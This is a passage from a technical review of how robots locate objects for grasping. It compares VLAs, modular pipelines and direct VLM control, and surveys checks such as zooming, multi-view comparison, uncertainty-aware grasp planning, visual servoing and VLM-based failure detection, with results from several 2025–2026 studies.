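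*Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* reports the same reliance on remembered positions. The robot had to put a bowl on the stove and then move it to the top of a cabinet. Four VLAs completed the first step in 79 of 80 attempts and the second in none. They moved towards the cabinet without picking up the bowl from the stove. The modular system, which located the bowl again before the second step, completed both steps in 16 of 20 attempts. In these tests the camera, gripper and frame were the same as in training, so calibration can't explain the VLAs' failure.

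### A general model steering the arm

The strongest evidence against modular pipelines comes from a small test on a real two-armed robot. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), Toloka, a company that sells datasets and model evaluations, compared several ways of using GPT-6 Astra. In one, Astra wrote a conventional pipeline that finds objects with SAM 3, builds a 3D scene and plans trajectories. In another, Astra controlled the robot directly from camera images.

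Each test had 20 fixed scenes. In the easier test, which had one object and one container, the pipeline succeeded in 60% of the scenes. In the harder test, the robot had to pick a named object from three and put it in the correct one of two containers. The pipeline succeeded in 30% of those scenes, and direct steering succeeded in 90%.

With so few scenes, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 15% to 52% for the pipeline and 70% to 97% for direct steering. They don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain whether the result would hold for other objects and better pipelines. Toropov says one engineer can now build such a pipeline in a couple of evenings. TiPToP, a more developed system, succeeded in 118 of 173 trials, although on different tasks.

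Toropov describes the pipeline's object identification as good, and better than what his team could achieve by training a VLA, which fits the results of Guo and colleagues. Most errors instead arose in situations the code was not written to handle, and the robot failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps. Similarly, in TiPToP, shape estimates and grasps caused far more failures than the VLM did.

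Astra is also not a VLA in the usual sense, because it is a general-purpose model with no training on demonstrations from this robot. Its success therefore doesn't show that learned localisation beats calibration. Feedback may explain more of it, because a model that keeps looking can correct its aim before the gripper closes. Astra did much worse when it had to choose from ready-made movements using text descriptions, with 25% success on the easier test. However, each attempt at direct steering cost about $5, and the team had to adapt the system to Astra's slow responses.

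### Choosing between the designs

Toloka's test compares two of the main designs on one robot, and *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* compares another pair in simulation. Sui and colleagues set out to compare three designs: VLAs, pipelines built around a small specialised detector, and agents in which a large multimodal model calls vision tools and issues commands. But they tested the pipelines and agents on finding objects and the VLAs on manipulation, so the study has no common success rate for comparing all three.

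Its results on finding objects still show a weakness of older pipelines. GroundingDINO identified about 40% of the objects in cluttered scenes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 82%. Requests such as "I need a tool to tighten the screws" often failed in a pipeline where a language model chose among GroundingDINO's boxes without seeing the image. Replacing the small detector with a current VLM removes much of this weakness.

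In the manipulation tests, the VLAs needed a lot of data to adapt to a new robot. Sui and colleagues tested two of them with extra objects on the table, and both became much less reliable. One of the VLAs, SpatialVLA, failed to pick up unfamiliar objects because it misjudged where to hold them. A VLA can make the same precision error as a VLM that points at the wrong part of a handle.

On this evidence, a VLA is likely to fail less when the robot, gripper and camera stay as they were in the demonstrations, the objects appear in similar places, and the robot rarely needs the instruction to choose between them. A wrist camera and training images from several viewpoints make the VLA less sensitive to a moved camera. A VLA also avoids the abrupt failures that a single bad depth reading can cause, and it can learn movements that a pipeline has no rule for.

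A modular pipeline is the safer choice when people ask for one of several objects, or when the developer often changes the gripper or moves the camera. But it needs reliable depth, an up-to-date calibration and objects that its grasp planner can handle. If the main difficulty is telling the VLA which object to take, a developer can combine the two approaches by giving the VLA an explicit target, as *Pointing-VLA* did.

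Having a general VLM steer the robot directly looks most promising for unfamiliar objects and odd shapes, where neither demonstrations nor hand-written rules exist. Each attempt costs $5 and takes many model calls, so this approach currently suits tasks that are rare, valuable and not urgent.

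## Can a robot catch a localisation error before the grasp fails?

A robot can check its target before it moves, while it plans the grasp, during the approach and after the attempt. Checks before the first movement usually take only computing time, whereas after a failed attempt the object may have fallen over or rolled out of reach.

### Declining to point

The earliest safeguard is for the model to return no point when the request doesn't fit the scene. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar safeguard in models that wrote plans instead of points. It used 1,250 images from robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, because they named an absent object, fit several objects, or were impossible or contradictory. A response counted as correct if the model declined or asked for clarification.

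The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 declined 16.5%, although it had correctly ignored requests for a missing wheelbarrow and drill in Google's own example. Across all six models, 41.3% of requests for absent objects were declined, but only 2.6% of requests that fitted several objects. If there are two different mugs on the table, a robot with one of these models will almost always pick one without asking. That is harmless if either mug will do, so the 2.6% partly reflects a strict standard.

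In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning made models less likely to decline an instruction. Changing the prompt helped much more. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 instructions that the models declined.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| With a rule about when to decline | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| With examples | 90.5 | 76.0 |
| With both | 93.6 | 88.6 |

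A longer prompt adds very little time. But every instruction in this test should be refused, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests to a robot are faulty, and the longer prompt makes the model refuse 90% of those but also 5% of the valid ones. The robot would then refuse about as many valid requests as faulty ones. A developer should try the prompt on ordinary requests before relying on it.

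### Zooming in

If the object is small in the image, the software can crop the area around it, enlarge the crop and ask the model to locate the object again. In the mug example, enlarging a crop of 160 by 120 pixels to 640 by 480 makes the mug 196 pixels wide instead of 49. In a model whose tokens each cover 28 by 28 pixels, the mug then spans seven tokens instead of fewer than two. This gives the model more tokens to represent the mug's edges, although enlarging adds no new detail. Graesser and Xu report a gain in instrument reading from a similar process, in which the model writes code to zoom in on the gauge before it places its points.

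*Entropy-Gradient Grounding* uses a VLM's uncertainty to decide where to zoom in. It computes the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. It then calculates how strongly each image token affects that entropy, crops the most influential regions and repeats the process until a stopping rule applies. The method improved results on seven benchmarks with four kinds of VLM and needed no extra training. However, it needs access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it with closed models that they access over the internet.

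Zooming in on the model's first answer mainly reduces precision errors. If the model chose the wrong mug, the crop will show that same mug in more detail. A tight crop can also cut out an object that the instruction refers to, such as the bowl in "the mug to the left of the bowl". Each crop requires another call to the model, and the software must convert the new coordinates back to the full image.

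### Asking several times

Besides averaging several answers to reduce scatter, the software can treat scatter as a warning and ask the person when the points are far apart. This check nearly always detects the ambiguity when a model chooses between two mugs at random, because five independent answers all fall on the same mug only 1 time in 16. It is much less reliable when the model consistently favours the wrong mug. If the model picks that mug 95% of the time, all five answers agree on it 77% of the time, leaving no scatter between the mugs to detect.

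Agreement between repeated answers measures consistency, which can be high even when the answers are wrong. Yeke and colleagues ran 100 of their instructions ten times with each model. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent in whether it acted or declined, but on the full benchmark it declined less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which itself acted on most of the faulty instructions. Repeated calls can run in parallel, so five answers take little longer than one but cost five times as much.

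### Looking from another viewpoint

A second view can expose errors that repeated questions about one image cannot. Suppose a second camera with the same focal length is 300 mm to the side of the one above the mug and points the same way. The software back-projects the point from the first image into 3D and calculates where it should appear in the second. If the depth reading came from the table instead of the rim, the predicted position is 25 pixels off, at the mug's edge instead of its centre. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLM that can call a tool to perform this kind of calculation.

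The same comparison would catch many of the failures that Lee and colleagues found with three cameras, where the software highlighted different look-alikes in different views. It would miss the error if a model chose the same wrong object in every view.

A robot with a movable camera can choose its viewpoint. *GraspView* (2025) builds a partial 3D model of a cluttered scene, renders it from candidate camera positions around the target, and has a VLM score each image for usefulness. *WB-RSI* (2026) tested a humanoid robot that turns at the waist to point the depth camera on its torso. In 20 layouts where the target started out of view, the robot found it and confirmed its position with a depth measurement in 14 or 15, depending on the model. With a fixed view it confirmed none, as expected when the target is out of sight.

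On 30 layouts, *WB-RSI* looked in six fixed directions and then centred the target, which confirmed 27 targets. This took 55.7% fewer calls than letting GPT-6 Astra choose every waist angle and nearly halved the time, including a time penalty for failures.

### Choosing a grasp that tolerates error

A planner can also choose a grasp that works even if the estimated position is slightly wrong. For example, a gripper that opens to 85 mm can close across either dimension of a box 40 mm wide and 70 mm long if the estimated position is exact. A planner that assumes it is exact therefore has no basis for preferring the short side. But if the sideways error has a standard deviation of 10 mm, the clearance formula gives a 98% chance of success across the short side and 55% across the long side.

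Many estimators return one pose and no measure of uncertainty. Sarowar and Kim therefore built a distribution, which they call a residual pose posterior, from FoundationPose's past errors. For each training image, they stored the difference between the estimated and annotated poses, along with ten features such as how well the estimated pose fits the depth readings. For a new image, the software finds the 64 most similar training images of the same object and draws 16 of their errors. It corrects the new estimate for each error, which gives 16 possible poses. If one of the errors came from an estimate that was 4 mm too close to the camera, for example, the corresponding pose is 4 mm farther away than the new estimate.

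The planner then simulates each of 16 candidate grasps at all 16 poses, under four combinations of friction, mass and centre of mass. The score of grasp a is

s(a) = (1/64) Σₘ Σₚ y(a, Tₘ, θₚ)

where Tₘ is a possible pose, θₚ is a set of physical properties, and y is 1 if the grasp succeeds and 0 if it fails. The planner chooses the grasp with the highest score. The table shows the results for the same 2,579 scenes in which Sarowar and Kim measured the effect of pose errors.

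| What the planner used | Successful grasps |
|---|---|
| FoundationPose's estimate, treated as exact | 79.1% |
| The same estimate, with as many simulations as the posterior | 81.4% |
| The estimate with normally distributed errors | 84.9% |
| The residual pose posterior | 85.9% |
| The annotated pose | 85.6% |

The second row shows that the extra simulations account for only about a third of the gain, and the rest comes from allowing for pose errors. The benefit was greatest where the estimate was poor but still passed the usual accuracy test. In 186 scenes with an error of 5% to 10% of the object's diameter, success rose from 79.6% to 98.4%. With heavily hidden objects, success rose from 68.3% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% when using the annotated pose.

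The score also helps the robot decide whether to act. In the quarter of scenes where each planner was most confident, the posterior planner's grasps succeeded 98.8% of the time and the ordinary planner's 90.2%. When Sarowar and Kim added a second view in the 22% of scenes with the lowest scores, overall success rose by only 0.4 percentage points, even though the software received the exact camera movement from the annotations.

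Computing the posterior takes 10.3 seconds of processor time per scene instead of 0.7, though the simulations can run in parallel. It also requires a 3D model of the object, which a household robot often lacks. Errors from the twelve other objects worked almost as well as those from the same object (85.4%), so a developer may not need annotated images of every item. But the outcomes are all simulated, and the software received a correct mask of the object each time. If a VLM had selected the wrong mug, all 16 poses would have been of that mug.

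A planner can also preview the arm's whole path. In *Auriga Technical Report*, the VLM sees each planned movement before the robot makes it, with the estimated clearance between the arms, any held objects and known obstacles. The robot succeeded in 42 of 50 episodes with previews and 36 of 50 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Without previews, it made about one movement per episode that the preview would have flagged as a collision risk.

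### Correcting the aim during the approach

The robot can next catch the error as the gripper approaches. If a wrist camera with the same focal length as the overhead camera looks at the mug from 0.2 m, each pixel covers 0.33 mm instead of 1.33 mm. A 10-pixel pointing error then moves the target 3.3 mm, and a 1° calibration error moves it 3.5 mm. The combined error has a standard deviation of about 5 mm, compared with 19 mm from the overhead camera, so the chance that the fingers clear the mug rises from 40% to about 95%. This assumes that the pointing error stays at 10 pixels even though the mug fills more of the image.

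*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a robot whose controlling agent arrived at this strategy itself. The agent had only a wrist camera and had to put seven cubes and blocks in a bin. It first raised the camera to 0.62 m above the table for an overview, then moved it 0.20 m because the bin touched the edge of the image. It judged the view from that height too coarse for grasping, so it decided to hover low over each object and look again.

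*Bounding Boxes as Goals* (Andreyev, Eum and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated correction on a small real arm. GroundingDINO draws a box around the target in the wrist camera's image. The software then turns the arm in proportion to the distance between the centre of the box and the centre of the image. It ignores very small offsets and smooths the rest over time so that the arm doesn't jitter. The table shows the results of ten trials per version.

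| Adjustment | Smoothing | Box followed | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before the grasp | Yes | Highest confidence | 4 |
| Repeated | No | Highest confidence | 5 |
| Repeated | Yes | First in the list | 4 |
| Repeated | Yes | Chosen at random | 3 |
| Repeated | Yes | Highest confidence | 8 |

The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with repeated adjustment and 4 of 10 with a single adjustment, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. Each trial took 4.0 seconds with repeated adjustment and 12.4 seconds with a single adjustment. One adjustment should take less time than several, so these figures are a poor guide to how much time feedback adds.

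Feedback can't correct a wrong choice of box. In the trial with randomly chosen boxes, the arm still corrected its aim, but often towards the wrong one. In the team's main test, the robot succeeded in 66 of 90 grasps. Most of the decline on harder scenes came from missed or wrong detections and hardware limits such as the camera's narrow view, problems that better steering would not have fixed.

Feedback removes calibration errors well if the camera can see both the gripper and the object. *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that, like the robot NICO, measures both positions with the same camera and moves the gripper by the difference, so shared errors cancel. An error in the camera's rotation still has an effect, but it shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. Once the gripper is 50 mm from the mug, the 1° error that misplaced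 the mug by 14 mm changes the measured gap by less than 1 mm.

This cancellation fails if the camera's estimate is wrong for only one of the two positions, as it was for NICO's hand. The gripper may also hide the object just before contact, so *Active Observation* mounts the camera on a second arm. If the detector's confidence stays low for several cycles, the first arm pauses while the second searches for a better viewpoint around the last known position. The system also turns the camera so its most accurate axes line up with the directions where the remaining error matters most.

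### Checking the result and trying again

After the attempt, the quickest check is to measure how far the gripper is open. If the fingers should be holding a 65 mm mug but have closed completely, they missed it. This takes no extra time, but it can't reveal that the robot picked up the wrong mug or later put it in the wrong place. To catch those errors, many systems show a VLM the images and ask whether the task succeeded.

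*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such checkers on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. About three quarters of the failures were natural rather than staged. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures caught, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 77%. FailBench did not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

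Checkers did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether a part is fully seated, none scored above 60%. The decisive detail may cover only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the recording to the relevant area raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 77.3% to 79.7%, as it corrected 223 wrong judgments but turned 160 correct ones wrong.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the best open model, and found a bias towards declaring success. In one recording, an apple fell from the gripper and never reached the bowl, but the model stated that it was clearly visible in the bowl. In another, grapes on the table appeared to be in the open gripper when seen from one camera. Two other cameras showed them on the table, but the model still answered that the robot had succeeded.

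Specialised training can help models detect failures, though the benefit may not carry over to new robots. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained InternVL3-8B on about 31,000 examples of successful and failed plans and actions. The resulting model, Guardian, compares images from before and after an action. On four test sets, it recognised 91% of successful actions and caught 76% of failed ones, though the detection rate for failures varied by type.

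| What went wrong | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 96% |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 89% |
| Gripper did not close | 86% |
| Wrong object | 85% |
| Wrong final position or state | 61% |

Guardian looks well suited to localisation errors because the first four rows include the most likely results of a bad point. Its balanced accuracy was about 84% on these test sets, but Navasardyan and colleagues measured only 63% across FailBench. On the eleven FailBench sources that did not come from Guardian's developers, it scored 59.6%, below the 63.9% scored by the model it was trained from.

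Pacaud and colleagues also measured whether checking improved the robot's results. Whenever the checker judged that an action had failed, the robot replanned or tried again, up to three times. A real arm made 60 attempts at three tasks under normal conditions and another 60 in which a person moved or swapped objects during the task.

| Checker | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
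| None | 34 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Trained, without written reasoning | 41 | 33 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

Guardian helped most when someone had disturbed the scene. In those trials, the robot's first position measurement was often correct when taken but wrong later, so measuring again could correct it. The untrained checker seems to have made results somewhat worse in undisturbed trials, probably by rejecting successful actions, although the drop from 34 to 28 could be chance.

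Retrying helps much less if the robot repeats the same mistake. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts and has a checker as accurate as Guardian was on its own test sets. The checker catches about 23 of the 30 failures and wrongly rejects about 6 successes. If each retry has an independent 70% chance of success, retrying each rejected attempt once raises the total to 84. If the model points to the same wrong place each time, the total stays at 70 at best, and the robot has spent time on 29 retries.

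Each check by Guardian takes 4.3 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. A version that omits the written reasoning takes 0.68 seconds and is slightly less accurate. Checking more often did not improve success in *Auriga Technical Report*. The robot succeeded 42 times out of 50 when the VLM chose where to pause and inspect the scene, and 37 times out of 50 when the robot paused after every gripper action that a later movement depended on, though chance could explain the difference.

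### Do the pointing model and the checker share mistakes?

If one VLM chooses the target and the same or a similar VLM checks the result, both may misread the scene in the same way. The two models may have been trained on similar images, and they often receive pictures from the same camera. For example, if the first model mistakes the sugar bowl for the mug, the robot lifts the sugar bowl, and if the checker also identifies it as the mug, the attempt counts as a success.

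FailBench offers indirect evidence. Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much two checkers' errors overlap by dividing the number of recordings both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average was 0.28, which is higher than independent errors would produce, although they conclude that the checkers mostly fail on different recordings. For Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it, the overlap was 0.27, compared with about 0.14 if their errors were independent. For the 8- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, it was about 0.40, compared with about 0.20.

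A majority vote of the three best checkers scored 78%, against 76% for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 82%. Eleven of the 13 checkers all failed on the same 59 recordings, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such overlap. Hard recordings and a few wrong labels could explain much of it, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. Either way, a second checker helps a robot least on the hardest scenes.

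Guardian's errors also tend to begin with perception. Pacaud and colleagues read its reasoning for 300 cases from three test sets. In 68% to 93% of the wrong judgments, depending on the test set, the first mistake was an inaccurate description of the images. None of these experiments paired a pointing model with a checker and counted how often the checker approved the pointing model's mistakes. A developer could measure this by recording grasps of the wrong object and testing whether the model that chose the object also approves the result.

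A check is more likely to be independent if it uses a different signal. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra force readings as well as images. A force where the arm should be moving freely suggests it has hit something, such as the rim of the mug. Because the model takes seconds to decide and contact can change within tens of milliseconds, separate software limits the force in the meantime. It splits each movement into small steps and drops any part that would press harder in a direction where the force is already above a limit.

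The system fully inserted 136 of 150 connectors across 15 types. It also completed all ten pick-and-place trials, but these averaged 357 seconds, about three quarters of which was spent on the model's reasoning and observations. For one connector, a faster mode and memory of earlier trials cut the time from 315 to 96 seconds.

Force readings can reveal a collision, but they can't distinguish between two mugs of the same shape and weight. If the request fits both mugs, the robot has to ask which one the person meant.
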